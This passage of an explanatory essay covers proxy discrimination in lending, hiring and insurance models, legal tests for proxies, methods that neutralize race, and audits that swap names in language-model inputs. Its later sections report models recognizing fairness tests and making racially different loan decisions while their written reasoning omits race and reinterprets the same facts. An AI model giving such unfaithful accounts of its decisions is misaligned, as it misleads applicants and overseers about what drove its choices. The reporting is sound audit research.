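| Kilbertus and colleagues | If people choose to label it one | If people choose to label it one |
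| Johnson | Probably not | Yes |
| *Feeney* | No | No |

### Two worlds with the same model

An invented example shows how much the choice of definition can matter. A lender has 1,000 past borrowers, 500 from each of two groups. Feature P is present in 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. Among borrowers with P, 66% repaid their loans, compared with 84% of those without it, so the lender decides to approve only applicants without P. The table gives two possible histories behind these figures.

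| Borrowers who repaid | With P | Without P |
|---|---|---|
| World A, Group 1 | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| World A, Group 2 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| World A, everyone | 330 of 500 (66%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |
| World B, Group 1 | 264 of 400 (66%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| World B, Group 2 | 66 of 100 (66%) | 336 of 400 (84%) |
| World B, everyone | 330 of 500 (66%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |

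In world A repayment depends only on the group, and in world B it depends only on P. A lender that doesn't record groups sees the "everyone" rows, which are the same in both worlds. The mutual information between P and the group is 0.278 bits in both worlds, and the lender rejects 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2 in each.

Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, P is a proxy in world A, because it predicts nothing within either group, but not in world B, where it lowers repayment by the full 18 points within each group. Swisher's test and that of Datta and colleagues give the same result in both worlds, because the model and its decisions are the same. Applying Johnson's definition requires knowing why P is more common in Group 1, and applying *Feeney* requires knowing why the lender chose P, but the table includes neither reason. Kilbertus and colleagues argue more generally that no criterion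 based only on how often features, groups, decisions and outcomes occur together can determine whether a model is fair.

Whether world A is worse than world B depends on what one objects to. In world A, the lender treats people as members of Group 1 because they have P. It rejects 100 people in Group 2 who repay 90% of the time and approves 100 in Group 1 who repay 60% of the time. In world B, everyone the lender rejects is a higher risk. Someone who objects to judging people by their group would object only to world A, while someone who objects to shutting most of Group 1 out of credit would have the same objection to both.

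### Does the choice need a theory of discrimination?

Hellman argues that nobody can choose between the definitions by studying what "proxy" means, because people use the word in all these ways and each describes a real relation. They usually want to know whether to treat a feature as though it were the protected attribute, and the answer depends on why the protected attribute gets special treatment. She compares this with voting. A club member can appoint another member as her proxy, but if the club's president picked someone to vote on that member's behalf, that person would not be her proxy in the sense that matters, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own choice.

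For discrimination, she thinks the answer depends on two prior questions. One is what it means to treat someone worse *because of* race. If it means that the decision-maker used race as a reason, only deliberate proxies count, and machine learning will almost never produce any, since an algorithm has no reasons of its own. If it means that race was among the causes, any of the main kinds of definition of a proxy could still be right.

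The other question is why the law protects race and sex but not, for example, the first letter of a surname. Hellman answers that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them. On this view, a feature is a proxy if acting on it conveys a similarly demeaning message. A hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex. Zip code is a closer case, but its use has a racial meaning because people know the history of redlining. A preference for students whose parents did not go to college is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black students.

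Johnson believes there can be a single correct description of proxies, and tests candidate descriptions against cases that feel morally dubious. Hellman replies that choosing these cases already brings in moral judgement. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, in the *California Law Review*, similarly argues that every definition of a racial proxy assumes something about how race and the proxy are connected. Some philosophers go further and say that being Black partly consists in social facts such as where a society makes people live. In that case, zip code may be part of race. Hellman thinks her approach makes this dispute less urgent because it would treat a feature the same way whether it was a proxy for race or part of it.

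The two worlds support her main claim, because a complete table of borrowers shows how they differ but not whether the difference should matter. Legislators can agree on a test without agreeing on a theory. Illinois legislators, for example, did not settle why discrimination is wrong before they banned employers' AI from using zip codes as proxies. But defending the test, or extending it to a feature that nobody foresaw, requires a theory.

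US courts also answer Hellman's first question in different ways, looking at reasons in *Feeney* and causes in *Bostock*. The laws have different purposes too. Prince and Schwarcz list several, including sharing risk, undoing past discrimination, preventing stereotypes and not deterring people from doing useful things. For example, an insurer that charges members of a support group more gives people a reason not to join, whatever message the higher price sends. Defining a proxy separately for each statute would therefore be easier to defend than using one definition for all of them.

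Hellman's own theory fits machine learning least well. A weighted sum of 500 purchases may track race closely, but it conveys nothing if nobody knows what it tracks, so the theory gives no grounds for objecting to it. The law professors Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose work Tschantz discusses, come close to accepting this conclusion. They argue that a hidden proxy with real predictive value does not reinforce prejudice, and they hesitate to condemn it before someone discovers the connection. Anyone who thinks the rejected applicants are wronged even before the discovery has a reason to look for another theory.

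### What would the proposed thresholds catch?

Swisher's ceiling of 0.1 bits is more lenient than it may look. With two equal groups, approval rates of 60% and 40% fail the four-fifths rule, but the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. The rates would have to be about 68% and 32% to reach the ceiling. The segregating model from the invented town would score zero, because it approves both groups equally often.

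Rare traits are another problem. If 1% of applicants carry a gene, an insurer that rejected exactly those applicants would score 0.08 bits, the maximum for a trait this rare, and pass. Swisher also suggests dividing the score by the entropy of the protected attribute and setting the ceiling at 10%, in which case this insurer would score 100% and fail.

Whether a feature passes any such threshold also depends on which population the auditor measures. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to the protected attribute worldwide, strongly related in the US, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. A vendor could truthfully report that its model passes in Georgia while an employer in Atlanta uses it to screen out mostly Black applicants.

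Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, proposes comparing models by their "proxy power" and perhaps capping it. One suggested measure is how much R², the share of variation in outcomes that a model explains, rises when the auditor adds race to the model. Under a cap of 5 percentage points, the model based on P would fail in world A, where adding the group raises R² by 7.7 points, and pass in world B, where it doesn't raise R² at all.

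But this measures what the features don't capture about race. Suppose that in world A feature P were present in 95% of Group 1 and 5% of Group 2, making it a much closer proxy. Adding the group would then raise R² by only 2.3 points, and the model would pass. The measure also fails on Fagan's own example, in which a bank predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, both of which matter only as signs of divorce. Fagan rightly calls them proxies, but together they explain all the variation in default, so adding marital status would not raise R² at all.

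Fagan's more basic rule is to remove a proxy if the model predicts equally well without it. That rule would keep P even in world A, because a lender that can't use the group predicts better with P than without it.

Most of these tests fail to identify pregnancy as a proxy for sex. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants are women, 20 of the women are pregnant, and an employer rejects those 20 and hires everyone else. It hires 96% of the women and all of the men, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The mutual information between sex and the decision is 0.02 bits, or 2% on Swisher's adjusted scale. The association measure that Datta and colleagues use is also about 0.02, because knowing that someone is a woman does little to help predict whether she is pregnant. Even under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, pregnancy might not be a proxy for sex, since it still predicts which women will soon take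 leave.

The law still treats this employer as discriminating by sex. Congress amended Title VII in 1978 to say so, and the European Court of Justice reached the same result in *Dekker*. Weerts and colleagues explain that European law treats a decision as direct discrimination if it rests on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. They suggest that claimants challenging an algorithm should show both that the model contains such a criterion and that it treats people worse for meeting it. A zip code where 80% of the residents are Black would probably not be linked closely enough to race. Unless a claimant could show that the lender chose it because of race, the claim would be for indirect discrimination, and the lender could try to justify its rule.

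## Does hiding the protected attribute solve the problem?

The usual way to keep a model from using race is to delete the race column before training. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, surveyed eight common prediction tools in US criminal justice and found that none took race as an input. Deleting the column guarantees that two people whose other inputs are identical get the same score. But if race affected the outcomes in the training data, the model will recover part of that effect from other inputs that correlate with race.

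### Where the weight goes

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show this with a lender whose clerks set interest rates by salary and race:

y = β₀ − x₁ − z

Here y is the interest rate, β₀ is a base rate and x₁ is the applicant's relative salary. Let z be +1 for white applicants and −1 for everyone else, so that at the same salary the others pay two percentage points more. The records also include the applicant's neighbourhood, x₂, which is +1 if wealthy and −1 if poor. The clerks ignored neighbourhood, but its correlation with z is r. Suppose the two racial groups are the same size, half the applicants live in wealthy neighbourhoods and half in poor ones, and salary is unrelated to race or neighbourhood.

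The lender now trains a model on these past rates without z. Least squares still finds the right weight for salary, but only neighbourhood is left to account for the effect of race. If neighbourhood gets the weight −b, the mean squared error is

E[(z − b·x₂)²] = 1 − 2rb + b²

because z and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is r. The error is smallest at b = r, so training produces

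ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

With r = 0.5, three-quarters of white applicants live in wealthy neighbourhoods and three-quarters of the others live in poor ones. Using neighbourhood reduces the error from 1 to 0.75. People in poor neighbourhoods now pay one percentage point more than people in wealthy ones on the same salary, although no clerk considered an address. The average gap between the racial groups shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, but white applicants in poor neighbourhoods pay 1.5 points more than the clerks would have charged them.

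Hiding race therefore removed three-quarters of the gap in this example. With one input, the share of the gap that returns is r², the square of that input's correlation with race. With many inputs, it is the share of the variation in race that they jointly explain. Zip code in the invented town has a correlation of 0.6 with race, so 36% of the gap would return. Many inputs that are each weakly correlated with race could together bring back nearly all of the gap.

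In Yang and Dobbie's general formula, a feature's weight when the model leaves out race is β₂ + β₃α, where β₂ is its weight when race is included, β₃ is the weight of race, and α is the feature's weight in a regression that predicts race. In the loan example, β₂ = 0, β₃ = −1 and α = 0.5.

Yang and Dobbie then examined 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom New York City courts had released before trial. Black defendants missed court 3.5 percentage points more often than white defendants with similar ages, records, charges and county incomes. Leaving out race changed the other weights only slightly. For example, a drunk-driving charge lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points instead of 6.4. The eleven inputs together explained 8.5% of the variation in race, which implies that they carried only about 0.3 points of the 3.5-point gap into the predictions. Yang and Dobbie nevertheless call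 the proxy effects substantial and report that removing them would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants in detention. Proxy effects would probably be larger for a lender with thousands of facts about each applicant.

Deleting the correlated features as well is rarely practical. Almost all of the eleven inputs correlated with race, so a court that dropped them would have little left to predict with.

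### Train with race, then neutralize it

To remedy this, Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed training the model on every input, including race. The race column then absorbs the effect of race, and the weight on neighbourhood falls to zero. When the model makes predictions, the developer replaces each person's race value with the population average. In the loan example that average is 0, so the formula becomes ŷ = β₀ − x₁, and people with equal salaries pay the same rate wherever they live. If the model is more complicated than a sum, the software can compute each applicant's prediction once for each race and average the results, weighted by group size.

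Whether the neutralized model is less accurate depends on which rates it is compared with. Against the clerks' actual rates, its error is 1, while the model that never saw race has an error of 0.75. Against the rates that unbiased clerks would have set, its error is 0, and the other model's is 0.25. A lender that checks its models only against its own past decisions will therefore wrongly conclude that the neutralized model is worse.

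*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) made both comparisons on real data. Tenev took 2,067,993 mortgage applications from 2018 and changed randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials, doubling their denial rate from 9.5% to about 19%. Tenev then trained models on the altered decisions and tested how well they predicted both the altered and the original decisions.

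| Treatment of ethnicity | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | AUC on altered decisions | AUC on original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 17.3% | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| Included in training, then averaged out | 13.5% | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Deleted, with a training penalty for unequal outcomes | 10.9% | 0.688 | 0.704 |

Deleting ethnicity left most of the artificial bias in place. Averaging it out removed more and lowered AUC by 0.006 on the altered decisions, but not on the original ones. Tenev gives no margins of error, so the tiny differences between the top two rows may be due to chance. The penalty narrowed the gap most, but its model was much worse at finding the applicants whom lenders had originally denied. None of the models could easily have returned to 9.5%, because Tenev set each one to deny as many people overall as were denied in the altered data.

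Averaging out ethnicity helps only if the bias depended directly on ethnicity. In a second simulation, Tenev denied applicants from the census tracts with the highest shares of Hispanic or Latino residents. Using the more favourable of the predictions for the two ethnic groups left two-thirds of the false denials of Hispanic or Latino applicants in place. Averaging over county as well as ethnicity worked much better, but it discards any legitimate predictive information in the county. The same limit applies to the two invented worlds of the previous section. Neutralizing the group would eliminate the weight on feature P in world A, where P only stood in for the group, and leave it unchanged in world B.

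Past discrimination may have shaped an input, such as salary, and the procedure may not correct for this. Grabowicz and colleagues would correct the salary before using it to set the interest rate, but that requires knowing how much discrimination affected it. Yang and Dobbie know of no systematic way to make such a correction for criminal records that reflect biased policing.

A feature may also mean different things in different groups. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) imagine a software company where the number of elective computing courses a candidate took predicts performance well for majority candidates but hardly at all for minority candidates. The minority candidates took fewer of these courses because they felt alienated there. A model that neutralizes race could still mark down capable minority candidates for taking too few courses.

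### What it would do to an insurance premium

In 2022 the actuarial researchers Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich proposed using the same kind of average to set insurance prices. The method suits European insurers, who have had to set prices without using a customer's sex since the *Test-Achats* ruling.

Suppose a woman with a small-engined car costs her insurer €400 a year in claims. A large engine adds €100, and being a man adds €200. The insurer has equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women drive large engines. If it ignores sex, it will charge €440 for a small engine and €660 for a large one. Only €100 of that €220 difference comes from the engine. If it instead trains the model with sex as an input and then averages the predictions over sex, it will charge €500 and €600. These prices differ by the €100 that a large engine adds, and they bring in the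 same total.

The insurer loses accuracy by doing this. Drivers of large engines cost €660 on average, so the insurer loses €60 on each and recovers the money from drivers of small engines. A rival that only deleted the sex column could charge those drivers €440 and win their business. An insurer would find it hard to adopt the method unless its competitors had to do the same.

### Editing the feature instead

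Lenders that identify a proxy usually remove it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes keeping an edited version of it instead. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

Sharma first measures a feature's "proxy capacity", meaning how strongly its most revealing values indicate membership of a group. The test divides the feature's values into regions, such as tenths of the applicants, and finds the region with the highest share of group members. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches

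T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants. The lender chooses B, which is how many times more common the region's values must be among members than among non-members. If π is 20% and B is 19, the threshold is 83%. Adjusting it to the size of the group makes the test equally strict for rare and common groups. The test would also identify pregnancy as a proxy for sex, which most of the measures in the previous section missed, because every pregnant applicant in that example was a woman.

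A second model edits the feature by computing a correction from each applicant's other inputs and adding it to the applicant's value. The developer trains this model to lower the highest group share while keeping the corrections small. The developer needs data on race only during training.

Sharma tried this on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The test identified education as a proxy for the census category "some other race", which covered 11.7% of people overall and 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Removing education lowered the model's AUC by 0.010, from 0.896 to 0.887 after rounding. One edited version of education reduced the highest share in any group to 16% and lowered AUC by 0.002. A stronger edit reduced that share to 14% but lost about half of what education had contributed. On artificial data with much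 stronger proxies, the edited features kept 68% to 90% of the original features' contribution.

Education was a mild proxy, however. Sharma set B to 3 for this test, and at 19 the threshold would have been 72%, far above education's 29%. A more serious weakness is that the lending model could undo the edit. The edited feature is the original plus a correction computed from the other inputs, which the lending model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn to compute the correction and subtract it to recover the original. Some of the accuracy that survives the edit may come from this. Passing the test therefore shows that no single input reveals much about race, but the model's decisions may rely on race as much as before. Sharma acknowledges that inputs can pass individually and still reveal the group together.

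### Can removing bias be discrimination?

These remedies all use race or sex to stop its influence. Ho and Xiang warn that courts may treat such methods as "algorithmic affirmative action" and apply strict scrutiny. Their plainest example is a lender that sets a different credit-score cutoff for each racial group. They compare this with the University of Michigan's practice of giving minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). They consider methods that use race only in training more attractive legally, but not safe. Other researchers have found that these methods can amount to disparate treatment in practice, and can be less accurate and less fair than a model that uses race openly. A method with those faults would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored.

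The comparison with *Gratz* is weaker for Pope and Sydnor's method because nobody in the loan example receives points for race. Changing an applicant's race while keeping the other inputs fixed would not change the rate. Compared with hiding race, neutralizing race lowers the rate for everyone in poor neighbourhoods, a quarter of whom are white, and raises it for everyone in wealthy ones. Yang and Dobbie similarly argue that strict scrutiny should not apply, because the developer uses race to avoid treating individuals differently by race.

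In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Pauline Kim argues, contrary to Ho and Xiang, that a court should first ask whether a particular step discriminates against anyone, and apply affirmative-action doctrine only if it does. Developers make many choices in building a model, and several models may predict equally well but disagree about individuals. A white applicant who would have done better under a different model was not entitled to have that model used. Kim argues that correcting unrepresentative data or redefining the target removes an unfair obstacle without preferring anybody by race. She finds it harder to say when a model may use race in making a prediction. She sees strong arguments for some such uses but thinks other strategies are probably illegal.

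*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits this reasoning. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam, although using them would have meant no promotions for Black firefighters. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

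By analogy, a developer who compares several models' racial effects before launch is in a safer position than an employer who throws out scores that applicants have already earned. Machine learning blurs this distinction because developers often retrain their models. If an employer sees a racial gap in one month's results and changes the model for the next month's applicants, it is reacting to results and designing a new test at the same time.

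### Collecting, testing, training and deciding

"Using race" can refer to four different acts, and the legal risk differs between them.

Collecting race is often lawful, and in some cases compulsory. Mortgage lenders must ask for it, Tenev notes, although they may not base decisions on it. Kim writes that collecting demographic data is so common that people rarely remark on it, let alone sue. *SFFA* did not forbid collecting race, because the case was about using race to choose between applicants. Lenders that can only estimate race have weaker tests for proxies. In Sharma's example, 95% of the people in one region belong to the group. If the estimates give each member a 90% probability of belonging and each non-member 10%, the region's estimated share is only 86%, and a test can miss a real proxy.

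Testing a model by race, as New York City's bias audits do, does not itself change any decision. The main risk is in how the company responds. If it finds a gap and does nothing, it has created evidence for plaintiffs, and if it reacts too late, it may face a claim like the one in *Ricci*.

The law is least settled on training with race. An applicant's own race has no effect in the finished model, but information about race helped to set every weight. The Office of Legal Counsel's view is that strict scrutiny applies whenever race "played a role" in a government decision, which could cover such a model. Yang and Dobbie argued in 2020 that a government could satisfy strict scrutiny because correcting historical bias in a model is a compelling interest. That argument is weaker since *SFFA*, in which the Court recognized remedies only for specific past violations of the law. An agency's best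 chance would be to show that its own officials had discriminated and that the correction matched the harm. Ho and Xiang recommended a similar defence, drawn from cases on government contracts. This defence requires the agency to produce evidence of its own wrongdoing, and would not help if its data reflected discrimination by society in general.

The federal changes of 2026 weaken private companies' legal reason to correct a model but do not remove the legal risk of correcting it. An employer that relies on *Ricci* must have strong evidence that it would be liable for disparate impact, which is harder to show if the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading of Title VII prevails. The CFPB's new rule does not protect a lender from a disparate-treatment claim over how it corrected its model. Courts may reject both federal positions, and some state laws still penalize discriminatory effects.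 A cautious company might still decide that deleting the race column is safest, even if it knows that some of the bias will remain.

Using race to make decisions carries the greatest risk. Separate cutoffs do this, as does any model that uses each applicant's actual race to make a prediction. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, notes that many fields of medicine do it anyway, using formulas that make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms. Pope and Sydnor's method arguably avoids this problem because it gives everyone the same value for race. In a complicated model, the software computes a prediction for each applicant as a member of every race, but the average of those predictions doesn't depend on the applicant's own race.

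## What does testing a model from outside show?

Rejected applicants, regulators and careful developers want to know whether a finished model responds to race, and they can often check without seeing its weights. In a paired-input test, they give the model two inputs that differ in one feature and compare its decisions. The method comes from experiments on human employers.

### Five thousand invented résumés

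For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They used Massachusetts birth records to pick first names that were far more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. They asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people linked to the wrong race. Then they assigned the remaining names to the résumés at random.

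Applications with white-sounding names got a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The gap was as large as the effect of about eight more years of experience. Better qualifications raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applications with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black-sounding names, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance.

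Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else on the résumés could explain the average gap. But the researchers couldn't send an employer the same résumé twice, so each employer got up to four different ones. White applicants did better for 111 of the advertisements and Black applicants for 46, and nobody could tell which of these decisions the name had affected.

A language model can process the same résumé twice without retaining anything from the first reading. A tester can therefore change only the name, even in the file of a real applicant whom the model rejected. The comparison is cleanest if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Testers can get close to this by setting the temperature to zero, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into picking each word. At higher settings, an unchanged résumé may get a "yes" and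 then a "no", so the tester has to run each version many times and compare how often each gets a "yes".

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs of résumés, one with a white name and one with a Black name. In 900 pairs both versions get the same decision. In 60 pairs only the white name gets a "yes", and in 40 only the Black name does, a gap of 2 percentage points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, estimates how easily chance could produce this. It uses only the 100 pairs that disagree. If names made no systematic difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either group, like the toss of a fair coin. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is

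χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 100 = 3.61

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 5.7% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. The −1 is a continuity correction, which adjusts for counts being whole numbers. Without it, the statistic is 4 and the probability is 4.6%, just below the cut-off. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the corrected version is considerably worse at detecting real differences. An employer and a plaintiff could reach opposite conclusions from the same 1,000 pairs, so a tester should choose the version before seeing the data.

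A better remedy is more pairs. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool, uses a formula from 1987. For a 5% cut-off and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, it becomes

n = [1.96·√d + 0.842·√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

where d is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the gap. If 10% of pairs disagree, a 2-point gap requires about 1,960 pairs and a 1-point gap about 7,850. With only 1,000 pairs, the tester would miss a real 2-point gap about half the time.

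Test results for one model are weak evidence about its replacement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points that is very unlikely to arise by chance (test statistic about 186). None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, even after a correction for the added risk of false alarms from running 14 tests.

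McNemar's test also detects only whether decisions flip more often in one direction than the other, so it misses flips that cancel out. Because but-for causation applies to each decision separately, a tester should report the number of flips as well as the gap.

### Why audits of language models disagree

Published audits contradict one another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one audit in which Black women got the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names across 750,000 prompts. These audits used different models, texts and questions.

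Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, studied how much the bias a model shows depends on what it is asked to do. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants.

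They didn't find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the rates of "yes" for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of less than half a point. The effect of being listed first in a ranking was about twice as large as the largest demographic difference, although that gap could be due to chance.

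The experiment also showed a problem with testing models on applications that are otherwise identical. When four applications differed only in names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also ranked applications equal when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. The ties are therefore not evidence that the models hid a racial preference, or that they had none. To get a usable ranking, Vohra and Ravikiran had to vary the quality of the applications and rotate the names among them. The models spontaneously described these requests as fairness tests only 2% of the time.

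### Features that nobody thought to test

A tester who swaps names learns only how names affect a model's decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for other features that affect a model's decisions but that its written reasoning rarely mentions.

Their software sorts a task's inputs into ten groups of similar cases and takes three inputs from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 inputs, without seeing the tested model's decisions, and proposes features that might matter. For each feature, a cheaper model writes two versions of an input, one that makes the feature prominent and one that removes it. Another model checks whether the versions differ in any other way. This check removed 42% of the proposed features.

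The tested model then writes out its reasoning and a decision for each version. The software starts with 200 inputs and adds more in stages. It drops a feature if the reasoning cites it as a justification in more than 30% of the pairs whose decisions differ, or if a significant result has become unlikely. Before testing begins, it applies the same 30% limit to the model's reasoning on unedited inputs. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant does. The software runs McNemar's test on the remaining features, dividing the 5% cut-off by the number of features tested, typically between 30 and 190.

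Arcuschin and colleagues ran this on seven models from 2025 and three tasks: 1,336 résumés from an earlier hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. They reported 52 effects, some of which are different ways of testing the same trait. In hiring the effects were roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Across all three tasks they ranged from 1.5 to 6.0, with an average of 3.4. Every effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. For four of the effects, Arcuschin and colleagues give the share of flipped pairs in which the reasoning cited the feature:

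| Model and task | Favoured version | Gap in approvals | Flipped pairs that cited the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female name and pronouns | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Spanish language skills | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |

The job advertisement in the Spanish example did not ask for languages. Two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone or suggested good English. An auditor who tested only names would have missed these effects, even though English proficiency can stand in for national origin, which US law protects.

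About a third of the published 95% confidence intervals include zero, which is odd for effects that passed such a strict test. This is probably because the formula for the intervals treats the two sets of decisions as separate samples rather than paired ones. For the ethnicity effect in the first row, the published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points. The reported p-value implies that about 150 of the 1,490 pairs flipped, roughly 120 of them in favour of the minority version. An interval calculated from those pairs would run from about 4.4 to 7.6 points.

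The reported effect sizes may be too large. At the usual sample sizes, the test could reliably detect only gaps of 4 or 5 points, so a smaller effect was most likely to pass when chance had inflated it. Arcuschin and colleagues call the sizes lower bounds because the strict test discards borderline cases, but discarding those cases makes only the number of effects a lower bound.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a Gemma model to favour or penalize certain features, either secretly or openly. The software found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It cannot find a feature that o3 never proposes.

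### Is a written reason proof of anything?

In one of the flipped pairs, the model's reasoning left out the feature that changed the decision, the applicant's race. A janitor with a stated income of $156,564 and a low credit score applied for a loan of $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian. Its reasoning described his income as "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raised the possibility of fraud. The model approved him when the application described him as African American, and its reasoning described the same income as strong. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one version.

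The study doesn't show how often models leave influential features out of their reasoning. The software reports a feature only if the reasoning seldom cites it, so the low citation rates among reported features partly result from that rule. But the study found such features in all seven models. Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to reduce the number of uncited effects. On loan applications, QwQ-32B, which had that training, had as many as a related model without it.

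Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic traits in its reasoning far more often than the other models did. For one feature related to race, it did so in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions it sometimes noted a trait and called it irrelevant. A reader can't tell from such a disclaimer whether the trait affected the decision, and the software would have excluded the feature either way.

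A model's written reasons are therefore poor evidence that it ignored race. Reasons that cite race are better evidence that it relied on race, but a tester still has to change the race and run the model again. This matters in disparate-treatment cases, where the plaintiff may argue that the employer's stated reason is a pretext, or cover for discrimination, as a Stanford introduction for machine-learning researchers explains. If an employer offered the model's reasoning as its explanation, the plaintiff could run the file again with a different name. If the model then changed its decision and justified the new one by reading the same facts differently, that would discredit the explanation. It is less certain that a court would call the explanation a pretext if nobody had tried to hide anything.

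### Does a new name change race?

The janitor's case also illustrates a deeper objection to paired tests. The tester meant to change only his race. The income on the form stayed the same, but it counted against him in one version and for him in the other.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is a mistake to detect discrimination by imagining that a person's race changed and nothing else did. In her view, social meanings and practices are part of what race is, not consequences that society later attaches to a physical trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the same argument about sex, and argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is.

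If so, making two files identical doesn't make two people alike. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) describes a prosecutor who reads that a Black man and a white man were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor would expect the Black man to be there and be surprised that the white man was. Giving the men the same location makes them alike in where they were arrested but different in how unusual their presence seems. Somebody must decide which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and that is a moral question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't reject experiments, but they want researchers to state and defend their answer.

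Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, replies that résumé studies need to change only a signal of race, not anyone's race. Weinberger borrows Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. If people step aside for a commoner wearing a cape, that shows they treat Royals differently, though it doesn't show why Royals have their status or whether they should. Similarly, changing the name on a résumé can show how an employer responds to race, provided the employer takes the name as a sign of race.

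Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to keep race itself as a cause. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card. Both "because it is crimson" and "because it is red" are correct explanations, at different levels of detail. Similarly, Mossé and colleagues treat race as the broader description and features such as ancestry, appearance and names as the details, so changing those features counts as changing race. The researcher must list the features that make up race, so that critics can challenge the choice.

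Weinberger's reply is enough to defend the narrower claim that the model responded to the signal. A tester knows which words changed and can see that the decision changed too, without settling what race is. Calling this a response to race requires more evidence, because a name can also suggest a social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callback rates with the education of mothers who chose each name and found little relationship. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that their test can't separate class from race.

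Testing several signals of the same attribute helps. In hiring, Arcuschin and colleagues found that three sets of edits suggesting a candidate was Black each raised QwQ-32B's acceptance rate, by 3.5 to 5.1 points. A quirk about particular names would be less likely to produce such a consistent pattern.

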